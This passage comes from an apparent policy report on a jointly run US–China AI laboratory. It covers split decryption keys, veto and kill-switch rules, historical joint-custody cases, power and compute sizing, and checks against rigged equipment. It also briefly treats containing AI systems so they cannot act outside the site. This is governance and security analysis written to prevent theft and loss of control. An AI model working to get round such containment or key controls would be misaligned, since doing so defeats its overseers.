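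With only two equal partners, a 30 per cent rule gives each a cut-off, as above. The missiles are harder to justify, because they would destroy chips but not a copy of the weights that had already left the building, and a government that had misread a rumour would be the most tempted to use them. A remote switch would need a signal from outside, which is awkward for an air-gapped site, though a simple on-off line that can carry no other data might be acceptable.

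### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Britain and the United States used two-party locks on nuclear missiles. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in Britain. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. Launch orders travelled down two separate chains of command, and each government could physically block a launch. As Twigge and Scott explain in *The Other Other Missiles of October* (2000), a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

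In 1960, an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, which revealed a fault in the two-key system that nobody had noticed on paper. The manufacturer and the US Air Force fixed the other missiles at once. Another launch officer recalled that working out how to get round the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently in order to find weaknesses. A joint site should pay people from both countries to find ways round its controls before any valuable model arrives.

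The vetoes were also unequal, even though the two keys were identical, because British crews staffed the squadrons and only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott think it is just possible that a British crew could have armed a missile without American consent, but find it virtually inconceivable that the lone American could have overridden the British.

The most worrying lesson is how quickly the governments gave up a safeguard that slowed the launch. The original plan was to store the warheads apart from the missiles. Preparing a missile would then have taken 24 hours if the warhead came from stores at the main bases, or 57 hours if it came from a central store at Lakenheath. With the warhead already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the governments decided to fit the warheads permanently,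 although American officials had promised Congress that they would keep the two apart. One description of the plan for the US secretary of state admitted that it strained the meaning of exclusive American custody, since the only real control the Americans still had was one of the firing keys.

Researchers at an AI site would feel a similar pressure. Unlocking a model every morning with two officials present is slow, and someone will suggest leaving it loaded overnight. The partners would have less excuse to agree, since they would not face the threat of a Soviet attack, but they would also have less reason to stay alert than two air forces did.

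Nobody is known to have launched a Thor improperly, and the last missiles left service in August 1963. The scheme therefore worked, but between close allies with a common enemy. It shows that two-key equipment can withstand daily use, but is much weaker evidence that the equipment can withstand a partner who wants to defeat it.

### Splitting the encryption key

The site could divide its decryption key between the partners using *threshold secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. This method turns a secret into several shares, so that a chosen number of them recover it completely and any smaller number reveal nothing. Simply cutting the key in half would be less secure, because each partner would have only the other half left to guess.

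The simplest version uses a straight line whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. Each holder receives a different point on the line. Two holders can combine their points to find the line, and so the secret, but one holder can't, because a line through a single point can have any slope.

Here is a small example. Let the secret be 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which works like a clock with 11 hours numbered 0 to 10, so that 13 becomes 2. Choose a random slope, say 3. The line is

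*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11).

1. The first holder gets *f*(1) = 10.
2. The second gets *f*(2) = 13, which becomes 2.
3. The third gets *f*(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

Any two holders can now work back to the line's value at *x* = 0. The first and second holders find that the line changes by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step, which is 3 on the 11-hour clock, so one step back from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders find that it rises by 5 − 2 = 3 in one step, so two steps back from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. The first and third holders find a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 on the clock, over two steps. That is 3 per step, so they also get 7.

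Alone, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 10. The slope could be any of the eleven numbers, so the secret could be too. A real system uses a number about 77 digits long, so guessing is hopeless.

Whoever picks the line knows the secret, so the rival partners should generate the line jointly, using a method in which no single machine ever holds the whole key. They should also combine their shares only inside a sealed device. Otherwise, if the first holder announced "10", the second could work out the key privately and then give a false number.

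### Should a neutral party hold a share?

The obvious arrangement is *two-of-two*, in which the United States and China each hold a share and opening anything requires both shares. A *two-of-three* arrangement adds a neutral holder, such as Switzerland, and any two of the three shares are enough.

The third share makes the site easier to run. If each holder is available 95 per cent of the time and their absences are unrelated, both holders in a two-of-two scheme are available 90.3 per cent of the time (0.95²), so the site can't open its models for about 36 days a year. In a two-of-three scheme, at least two holders are available 99.3 per cent of the time (0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05), which reduces this to fewer than three days a year.

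But either rival can now open the models with the neutral holder's help. The United States would need China's agreement to read the weights in a two-of-two scheme, whereas in a two-of-three scheme it needs only to persuade, threaten or hack the Swiss. The neutral share therefore becomes extremely valuable, and the partner with more influence in Switzerland gains an advantage that the treaty did not intend.

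Adding neutral holders reduces this risk. The partners could create five shares, one for each rival and three for different neutral countries, and require any four. One rival would then have to win over all three neutrals. If each neutral had a 10 per cent chance of giving in, and they decided independently, the risk would fall from 10 per cent with one neutral holder to 0.1 per cent with three. The risk could be higher in a real crisis, because the same threat might work on all three.

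A simpler option is to keep the two-of-two requirement and give each partner a second custodian who holds the same share. A partner is then unavailable only when both of its custodians are absent, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time.

| Arrangement | Time available | Whose help one rival needs to open the models |
|---|---|---|
| Two-of-two | 90.3% | The other rival |
| Two-of-three | 99.3% | The neutral holder |
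| Four-of-five, with three neutral holders | 97.7% | All three neutral holders |
| Two-of-two, with two custodians on each side | 99.5% | The other rival |

The last arrangement looks best for rivals. It handles absences caused by illness or cancelled flights better than a neutral holder would, and it leaves each government's veto intact. It doubles the number of places where a thief could steal a share, but one side's share is useless without the other's. It doesn't stop a government from refusing on purpose, and it shouldn't, because each partner is joining to get the right to refuse.

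All of these schemes protect the weights only in storage. The weights must be decrypted to run the model, because the chips compute on the actual numbers. Once both partners have approved a session, the whole model sits in the machines' memory, where dividing the key no longer protects it.

Some recent AI chips narrow this gap by keeping a model encrypted until it is inside the chip's own package, so the computer's operator can't easily read it. But both partners would have to trust the chip's maker, which would probably be American, and a government that had captured the machine could take its time attacking the hardware. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout are far too slow for a large model.

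Shorter sessions help somewhat. A model that runs 40 hours a week is exposed for 24 per cent of the time, which is useful if a crisis breaks out unexpectedly at night. But a partner planning a seizure will know the timetable and come during working hours. The cut-offs and fast deletion are therefore the main protection for a running model, while divided keys protect the backups. Neither does much to prevent theft by an insider with a legitimate reason to be at the keyboard.

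### Votes and deadlocks

Someone has to decide when to turn the keys. The most detailed voting rules are in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill presents as unfinished work. The project he proposes would build AGI rather than only study safety, and it is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites.

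The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. China could join later. Each member's share of the votes would depend on how much it invested.

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them.
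- Countries that obeyed the project's rules would receive 10 per cent, whether or not they had joined.
- Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote.

The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The founders together have 67 per cent of the votes, just above the two-thirds needed.

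The second condition provides most of the protection, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent and non-voting shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It could then pass major decisions by itself, including amendments to the treaty. The omission may be a drafting slip, but a powerful member's lawyers would find it.

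MacAskill supplements votes with physical and technical controls. Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them so that decryption needed two-thirds of the founders. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method for this. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. But the project would sell access to its models, so it would have to keep some of them decrypted all day in data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The kill switches would therefore probably protect the other founders more than the encryption would.

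According to another footnote, the United States might not accept such switches. In a milder version, which MacAskill credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This would suit a joint-custody site rather well, because a partner that disabled its half of the chips would bear the loss itself, and a seizure could capture no more than the other half.

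Weighted voting wouldn't suit the site, because neither of two equal rivals would have a majority. If neutral members had the casting vote, the United States or China could be outvoted on its own secrets, and neither is likely to accept that. Both would insist on a veto. The treaty's main task is then to set out what happens when they disagree, which should vary with the decision.

| Decision | Whose consent | If the partners disagree |
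|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, or deletion of a running copy | Either partner | The stop or deletion goes ahead |
| Work already in the approved yearly plan | None needed | It continues until the plan expires |
| New experiment | Both | It does not start |
| Taking data or equipment out | Both | Everything stays inside |
| Medical care and urgent repairs | The site's director | They go ahead, and the partners argue later |
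| Destroying the sealed backups | Both | The backups stay sealed |

These defaults favour caution, so either partner could stop all research for as long as it liked. A government might do so to gain leverage in a trade dispute. The treaty could discourage this by making the partner that stopped the research pay the whole cost of the idle site. Some abuse would remain, and the partners would have to accept it so that each could protect itself.

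### Forty years of joint custody at Spandau

Spandau Prison in West Berlin is the closest thing to a long test of these rules between enemies. From 1947, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union jointly held seven senior Nazis there. Each country supplied a governor, and the four took turns in charge. Every decision had to be unanimous, according to Gateway to Russia's *U.S. and USSR jointly ran this UNIQUE prison*. The staff inside were of mixed nationality, and the four governors shared an office and spoke German to each other, according to Time's *The Seven Inmates*. One country's troops guarded the walls outside for a month, then handed over to the next.

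The arrangement survived 1948, when the Soviet delegations walked out of the bodies that governed Germany and Berlin, and Soviet forces blockaded the city's western sectors. According to Goda's *Tales from Spandau*, the prison and an air safety centre were the only places in the city where the four powers went on working together. The Soviets stayed because they wanted to keep punishing the prisoners, and the Western governments stayed because they feared that leaving would weaken their right to be in Berlin. These reasons, which had little to do with friendship, kept *W* high in the inequality.

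The rules made it hard to deal with anything new. Goda notes that the prison had no governing body after 1948, and no procedure for parole, hospital visits or a prisoner's death. When Baldur von Schirach, the former leader of the Hitler Youth, needed eye surgery, the staff had to wait for Moscow's approval before taking him to hospital. Marten Van Heuven, a legal adviser to the American mission, recalled this in an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' memories. He also said that the Western allies repeatedly sought the release of Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, and that the Soviets always refused. Hess was the only prisoner for more than 20 years.

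Joint custody was expensive for so few prisoners. Time reported that when three remained in the 1960s, the four countries still sent 79 soldiers, officers and civilians in rotation, at a cost of $106,750 a year. West Germany paid the bill.

Copying the monthly guard rotation at Spandau Prison would be a mistake. During Britain's months, British troops controlled the walls of a prison that was already in the British sector, and they could have taken it in an afternoon. Nobody minded, because an elderly Nazi was not worth seizing. At an AI site, the same rotation would give each rival a month in which to seize the model weights. Spandau is good evidence that hostile governments can share a building for decades, but almost no evidence that they can share one containing something each wants to take.

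### Mutual dependence on the Space Station

A different approach is to build the site so that neither partner can run it alone, as with the International Space Station. According to NASA's guide *The International Space Station*, last revised in July 2024, Russia provides the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar arrays send extra power to the Russian segment. American gyroscopes control the station's orientation from day to day, but Russian thrusters take over when spacecraft dock. The two segments can't operate separately, and taking them apart would be very difficult.

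Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely tested this dependence. The head of the Russian space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, responded to American sanctions by suggesting that Russia might leave and let the station fall. Later that year, Russia announced that it intended to withdraw, according to Physics World's *Future of the International Space Station unclear*. But the crews stayed, and the two countries agreed that same year to carry each other's crew members without payment, so that at least one American and one Russian would always be aboard to run their own segments. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* reports that Russia extended its commitment from 2028 to 2030 in July 2026. NASA confirmed in November that the crew exchange would continue, the Russian magazine Profile reported in *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030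 года* (2026).

But the United States used those years to become less dependent on Russia. Because Russia might have left as early as 2028, NASA asked for demonstrations that American cargo ships could raise the station's orbit, according to *SpaceX Dragon cargo capsule boosts ISS higher above Earth in key test*. In 2025, SpaceX flew a kit that could supply about a quarter of the propulsion the station needs in a year, CBS News reported. A threat to leave gives the other partner a good reason to build a backup, which weakens later threats.

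Mutual dependence didn't settle technical disputes either, even though both governments had good reason to want the crew safe. NASA and its Russian counterpart still disagree about how serious the air leaks are in a tunnel in the Russian segment of the International Space Station. In June 2026, during an argument over how to patch one of the leaks, NASA told its astronauts to prepare for a possible evacuation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

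An AI site could apply this principle by giving one partner the only staff trained to run the cooling and the other the only staff trained to run the computer network. A partner that seized the site would then be unable to operate it. This method protects the model weights much less. Neither partner can take the Space Station home, but either could run a stolen model on its own chips elsewhere, even if running it at the site had required both partners' engineers. The partners would therefore still need keys and deletion to protect the models.

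### Leaving and closing down

MacAskill's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal or dissolution. It is an interim arrangement that would last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. A site shared by rivals needs exit rules from the start, because a partner that has decided to leave has no future cooperation to protect. Once it makes that decision, the original threshold of 0.3 drops to 0.1.

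If a partner first gives a year's notice and the two sides then discuss the models, both have a year in which seizure is unusually attractive. The treaty should instead require that, on the day notice arrives, staff delete every decrypted copy, seal the backups and stop all work on secret models. The notice period would then be used for tasks that take a year, such as shipping chips home and finding jobs for the staff.

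Who keeps the weights depends on where they came from. An openly released model needs no rule. A company that deposited a model already has a copy, so the site should delete the one it holds. The difficult case is a model that the partners trained together, for which they have three realistic choices.

The partners could agree that each will take a copy of the model when the site closes, which would discourage seizure long before then. If a guaranteed copy is worth 40 to each partner, *W* rises from 20 to 60, and the chance of success needed to justify a seizure rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A partner that seized the model would gain only sole possession of something it was going to receive anyway. But after the closure two governments would have the model without the joint safeguards, so the rule is unsuitable for a model that researchers had deliberately made dangerous.

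The partners could delete the model. This is the right choice for dangerous versions of open models, which are no longer needed once the experiment ends. But if the partners agree to delete a valuable model, each has a motive to take a copy first, because deletion would leave both with nothing.

Or the partners could leave it encrypted and keep their separate shares of the key. This postpones the argument, and until they settle it, someone has to look after the custodians and the drives. The arrangement would be a smaller version of Spandau prison, with the same risk that no one would have the authority to close it.

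Spandau closed fairly smoothly because the four powers had planned for it. In 1982, they agreed to demolish the building as soon as possible after Hess died, so that it wouldn't become a shrine. He killed himself in August 1987, and a contractor working for the British had pulled the prison down by the end of September. Jonathan Greenwald, a former American legal adviser in Berlin, told ADST that the British had acted unilaterally, on an understanding with the Americans and French. Goda's account of a four-power agreement is probably more reliable, because he worked from the archives and Greenwald had left his Berlin post in 1977.

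The four governments' last disagreement was over the prison's records. Soviet officials wanted to destroy them, but the governments settled on microfilming nearly 84,000 pages and giving each power two sets. The files were easy to divide because they gave nobody a military advantage. The partners in an AI site should choose a rule for each joint model before they start training it, while neither yet knows whether it will be worth taking.

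## Building the power supply and the data centre

Training a joint model takes a far bigger site than studying existing models. The training site could need as much electricity as 100,000 homes, while a laboratory for small and openly released models could run on what a large village uses.

### How much computing 100 megawatts can support

The example here is a site with a 100-megawatt (MW) supply and chips like Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and which analysts still use as a unit of computing power. The power allowance is 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including each chip's share of the servers, network and cooling.

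1. Dividing 100,000 kW by 1.4 kW gives about 71,000 chips.
2. Each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. This is roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they do about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ a second.
3. There are 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so a training run of that length could use about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The figure of 1.4 kW per chip is slightly low. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, says 100,000 H100s need more than 150 MW, or more than 1.5 kW each. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, imply about 1.3 kW on average during training but 1.7 kW at full load. A power station has to cover the full load, so the site might be able to power only 59,000 chips.

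Even so, the site could repeat GPT-4's training run in eight and a half days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original run, which took 90 to 100 days according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. A training run at the site would pass the MAGIC proposal's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten hours. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The site would need five to seven months for that, depending on how efficiently its engineers used the chips. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but developers now publish few such figures.

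The site would still be small by commercial standards. The largest data centre by power in November 2026 was the one Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Its computers alone can draw about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first by computing power, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, or 21 times as much as the example site. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for the two years it takes to build a very large data centre, the record would grow about elevenfold before the site opened. A joint laboratory meant to keep rivals equal would have to match that growth.

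Newer chips would help. Nvidia says 100 MW can run 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which went into full production in 2026. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, these could do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days using 16-bit numbers, enough to train another Grok 4. With less precise 8-bit numbers, which most frontier developers now appear to use according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the total could reach 2.2 × 10²⁷. But Nvidia's power figure leaves little to spare. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that each chip draws between 1.8 and 2.3 kW, depending on its setting, so 40,000 of them would use 72 to 92 MW before counting cooling. The site would probably have to run them at the lower setting.

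Using Chinese chips would roughly halve the original total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia whose computers use 170 MW to do the work of 81,000 H100s. At that rate, after allowing for cooling, a 100 MW site would match 34,000 to 40,000 H100s. The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Using Huawei's chips would not free the site from American export controls either. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that Huawei had probably made its Ascend chips in breach of those controls, and that anyone who used them without American permission, in any country, risked breaching the controls too.

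### A site that only studies existing models

Now suppose the partners do not plan to train a large model. They buy 128 servers with eight H100-class chips each, or 1,024 chips in all. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of two servers, so 64 teams could each run their own copy. The whole site would need about 1.4 MW.

It could also train the small models with deliberate faults that researchers would use to test their methods. As a rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which the 1,024 chips could do in about two and a half days.

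| Site | Power | Computing power, in H100s | Time to repeat GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small site | 1.4 MW | 1,024 | 20 months |
| Large site with Huawei chips | 100 MW | 34,000 to 40,000 | 15 to 18 days |
| Large site with H100s | 100 MW | 71,000 | 8.5 days |
| Large site with Rubin chips | 100 MW | About 160,000 | 4 days |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW for the computers alone | 1.5 million | 10 hours |

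A small site could also open much sooner. *Isambard-AI* (2024) reports that engineers on a British research supercomputer showed they could have a modular data centre ready in two to three months. Modules arrive largely finished from a factory, which saves time but means the partners have to trust the factory.

### Gas, nuclear or solar power

An ordinary grid connection with backup generators would be cheapest in Geneva or Singapore. A private power station makes more sense on a leased island, where the grid may be too small, or in a country whose government might cut off the electricity to pressure the partners.

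A gas plant can burn liquefied natural gas (LNG), which producers chill to about −162°C so that ships can carry it. At 50 per cent efficiency, generating 100 MW of electricity takes 200 MW of heat, or about 17,300 gigajoules a day. A tonne of LNG provides roughly 49 gigajoules, so the plant would burn about 350 tonnes a day.

A government could then put pressure on the site by stopping fuel deliveries, and how much pressure would depend on the size of the storage tank. A standard LNG carrier brings about 75,000 tonnes, enough for seven months, and one large tank can hold the whole cargo. With that much storage, the site could run for months after a ship was stopped, which would give its managers time to find another supplier. A tank that held only ten days of fuel would save money, but the managers would have to give in much sooner. China would also object to relying on the United States,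 the world's largest LNG exporter. Qatar is an obvious alternative, but its ships have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, whose reopening was part of the draft agreement between the United States and Iran.

If time is short, planners could use mobile gas turbines, which appear to have supplied most of the power for training Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. These can arrive within months but use more fuel than an efficient permanent plant. At 35 per cent efficiency, the site would burn about 500 tonnes of fuel a day. An efficient permanent plant takes two or three years to build, and buyers in 2025 often had to wait several years for a large turbine.

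A nuclear reactor of the same output would use about two and a half tonnes of enriched uranium a year and could run for 18 months or more between refuelling stops, so a blockade would hardly affect it. But reactors are slow to build. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia started up about seven years late. Russia took 12 years to build and connect the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating power station that produces 70 MW. China allowed just under five years for Linglong One, a 125 MW reactor begun on Hainan in 2021. The host would also have to accept the radioactive waste. Bombing the site as a last resort, which the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy allows, would be far more dangerous with a reactor next door.

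Solar power needs no fuel but a lot of land. A project in Abu Dhabi combines 5,200 MW of panels with 19,000 MWh of batteries to supply a steady 1,000 MW. A plant a tenth that size would suit the example site and cover about ten square kilometres, nearly two-thirds of the area of the city of Geneva. A plant in Geneva would need many more panels because winters there are dark. In a sunny country, the small site would need only about 0.14 square kilometres of land.

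| Source for 100 MW | Build time | Land | Fuel in a year | Effect of a blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Months for mobile turbines, several years for an efficient plant | About 0.1 km², plus a tank and jetty | About 128,000 tonnes of LNG | The site stops when the tank is empty |
| Nuclear | Five years at best, often more than ten | Less than 1 km², plus a safety zone | About 2.5 tonnes of uranium | None until the next refuelling |
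| Solar with batteries | One to three years | About 10 km² | None | Output falls slowly as parts fail |

These rough figures for good sites favour solar power on a sunny island with enough land, and gas where land is scarce. Nuclear power would suit only a site that the partners expected to keep for decades.

The partners should give the locks, cameras and deletion equipment a small, separate power supply. During a blockade, they could stop the large experiments and cut the site's use to 5 MW, which would make a month's gas last more than a year. A blockade would disrupt research, but it is much less serious than a raid because it wouldn't give anyone the weights.

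### Water, spare parts and replacement chips

Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Data centres consume an average of 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, according to the Epoch AI estimate for Grok 4. At that rate, a 100 MW site would use 4.3 million litres a day. A dry island could desalinate that much seawater with less than 1 per cent of the site's power. Rubin chips may need much less water, because they can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C. In most climates, fans can cool liquid to that temperature without evaporating water.

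Broken parts are a bigger worry. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 71,000 chips would have about 12 such faults a day. Many of these faults need only a restart, but the site would still need to keep spare chips.

A single failure in some of the larger parts could close the site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a visit to an American data centre with former special forces soldiers, who thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a facility worth $2 billion. The centre's security chief expected repairs to take at least six months. Many critical components also have waiting lists of several years. The site should therefore keep a spare transformer and spare pumps from the first day, preferably in a different building.

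Chips also go out of date. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49 per cent more AI computing each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, someone buying four years later gets almost five times as much computing for the same money. Older chips are hardly a problem for research on a small model with a known fault, but open-weight models may grow until old machines can no longer run them well.

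### What the site would cost

A 100 MW site would cost about $3 billion, based on Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total supply. Roughly two-thirds of that would pay for servers and networks, and the rest for land, buildings and electrical work. SemiAnalysis puts the servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s at more than $4 billion. Scaling that down to 71,000 chips and adding Epoch AI's construction costs gives a higher total of about $3.9 billion.

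Neither estimate covers a remote location, two sets of locks or duplicate equipment. A private power station could also cost much more than a grid connection. Solar power for the site would cost around $600 million at the same rate as the roughly $6 billion Abu Dhabi project, and a nuclear plant would cost roughly $1.5 billion at the same rate as the Vogtle reactors. A total of $4 billion to $6 billion therefore seems reasonable for the large site.

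Replacing the servers and network would cost another $2.2 billion every four years, or about $540 million a year. Gas at $600 a tonne would cost about $77 million a year, so even if its price doubled, the chips would remain the main expense.

The small site costs far less. SemiAnalysis reports that an H100 server costs about $250,000, including its share of storage and networking, so 128 of them would cost about $32 million. Construction at Epoch AI's rate would add about $14 million. Physical security could easily cost more than the computers, which is another reason to ask whether the research needs it.

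A joint laboratory that tried to stay the best in the world would have no fixed price. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a partnership of countries other than the United States and China, projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. By September 2026, Epoch AI already put the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion. The projection and Epoch AI's estimate may not cover exactly the same costs, but the projection was clearly too low.

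### Trusting equipment that a rival made

The United States learned in Moscow how hard it is to remove listening devices built into a structure. Soviet workers began building a new American embassy there in 1979, and they cast many of the concrete pieces off site, without American supervision. By 1985, American experts had found so many listening devices in the building that the United States sent the workers away. Some devices were inside the concrete, so removing them meant taking the building apart.

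Congress argued for years about whether to demolish the embassy building. In December 1991, the head of the Soviet security service gave the American ambassador plans of the devices, but the Americans couldn't be sure that the plans were complete. They eventually removed the top two floors and built four new ones with American workers and imported materials. The embassy opened in 2000.

China also has reasons for suspicion. In January 2002, newspapers reported that Chinese officials had found more than 20 listening devices in a Boeing 767 that American firms had fitted out for President Jiang Zemin. Workers at a joint site should pour all the concrete there while inspectors from both countries watch. Even if this delays construction by a few weeks, that is much better than finding a bug inside a finished wall.

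Harris and Harris are pessimistic about checking equipment that others have made. They say most electrical substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors, and that investigators have found such electronics in Chinese-made transformers, though the American government is not known to have published proof. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to final installation. Harris and Harris want a secure American project, and their account is hard to check because much of their evidence is anonymous or redacted. Two rivals can't both have complete control of the supply chain, so they need methods that make tampering likely to fail.

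*Random selection* works well for goods that the site buys in large numbers. Suppose a supplier tampers with a share *f* of the servers, and the other partner picks *k* at random to take apart. The chance that the sample contains no altered server is about

(1 − *f*)^*k*.

If the supplier altered 1 per cent of the servers, taking apart 300 chosen at random would leave about a 5 per cent chance of missing every altered one. At $250,000 each, this would cost $75 million if nobody could use the servers again. But if the supplier altered just one server out of 9,000, a sample of 300 would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including it. Random checks discourage widespread tampering but do little against a single rigged machine. The site's designers should therefore make sure that no single server can unlock the weights or switch off the alarms.

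*Duplicate purchase* suits items that the site needs only one of, such as a large transformer. The partners order two, pick one at random on delivery and take it apart. If the inspectors know what to look for, they would catch a supplier that rigged both units, but a supplier that rigged only one would have an even chance of escaping detection. Buying three units and taking two apart reduces that chance to one in three. To prevent either partner from rigging the draw, both can write down a number in secret, reveal their numbers at the same time and use the sum to choose which units to take apart.

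*Joint inspection* would take place before installation, with engineers from both countries present. They should pay particular attention to the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server and runs even when the server is off. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70 per cent of these chips, according to Harris and Harris. Chu and colleagues report that one of the networking modules in Nvidia's standard Rubin design also contains an ASPEED controller. Most of the largest cloud companies replace that module with their own, and the site could do the same.

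*Sealed transport* protects equipment between the factory and the site. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the US National Security Agency opening parcels of network equipment on their way to customers, adding hidden devices and sending them on. Guards from both partners could travel with each shipment and check the seals on arrival. The seals should have random patterns that the partners photograph at the factory, so that nobody can replace a broken seal with a copy.

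None of these methods can fully check an advanced chip. A Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, and Chinese engineers would need Nvidia's secret designs to know whether each one belonged there. American engineers would have the same problem with a Huawei chip. The partners could run the same calculation on both kinds of chip and compare the answers, which should catch a chip that falsifies results but not one that secretly stores sensitive data.

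### Red and green lights in the Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced a similar problem with measuring instruments. Between 1996 and 2002, under the Trilateral Initiative, they worked out how inspectors could confirm that material from dismantled nuclear weapons stayed out of new ones. The inspectors had to measure the plutonium in a sealed container without learning secrets about the weapon's design.

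The engineers' answer was an *information barrier*. The detector sent its readings to a closed computer, which compared them with agreed limits and lit a green lamp for a pass or a red one for a failure. The host country had to be sure that the machine did not record any secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that it did not always show green. Each side therefore wanted to be the last to check the machine.

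To solve this, the host could supply several identical machines, and the inspectors could choose at random which to use and which to take away for examination. A machine that had measured a real weapon part could never leave, because the host would fear that it still held secret readings, so the inspectors had to do their most thorough checks on machines that had never measured anything secret.

A server at a joint site would be in the same position once it had held a deposited company model. The partners should finish all dismantling before installation and destroy faulty parts on the premises. They would then lose the usual warranty replacements, since manufacturers normally want the broken chip back.

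The initiative ended without any routine inspections, because neither government put its weapons material under the scheme. Russian and American engineers continued some of the technical work and demonstrated a prototype at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov in 2009. Engineers from rival states can evidently build this kind of equipment together, but nobody knows whether it would withstand a host determined to cheat.

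### What payment in parts did to ITER

Each partner may prefer to contribute equipment instead of cash, because the money then goes to its own companies. In the ITER fusion project in France, the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States supply most of their contributions as finished parts. Several members often make pieces of the same component so that each of them learns the technology.

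Parts made by different members have to fit together. South Korea agreed to make four of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vacuum vessel, and Europe the other five. In 2022, ITER announced that the edges of the first sections were too uneven for the planned welding, and that cooling pipes on another component had cracked. Repairs took years, and in 2024 the project moved the start of research from 2025 to 2034 and estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion. The pandemic and the novelty of the machine also caused delays, but payment in parts made them harder to manage because the central organisation could not simply switch suppliers when a member's factory fell behind.

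A data centre consists mostly of ordinary industrial products, so the parts should fit together much more easily. But contributions in kind would increase distrust, because every transformer or server would come from one of the rivals. The partners could limit such contributions to the chips, which the United States might insist on lending anyway, and pay cash for nearly everything else. Makers in neutral countries could supply the pumps, cables and transformers, but the partners would still have to inspect them, since the Swiss firm Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines to governments that trusted its neutrality. The site's director should also have a reserve fund and the right to buy a substitute at a partner's expense when its delivery is more than a few months late.

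## Keeping the site isolated

Staff, food, spare parts, software and research results would keep crossing the site's boundary. Checking everything that goes in or out is most of the work of isolating the site, since leaving out the internet cable is easy.

The checks must keep thieves from copying the model weights, outsiders from sabotaging the research, and AI systems from acting on anything outside the site. A thief has to get a very large file out of the site, but sabotage only takes a small file brought in, so the two call for opposite precautions. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, was about half a megabyte, but it wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control computers had no internet connection. Investigators think someone carried it in on a USB drive, perhaps without knowing.

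### From the living quarters to the data centre

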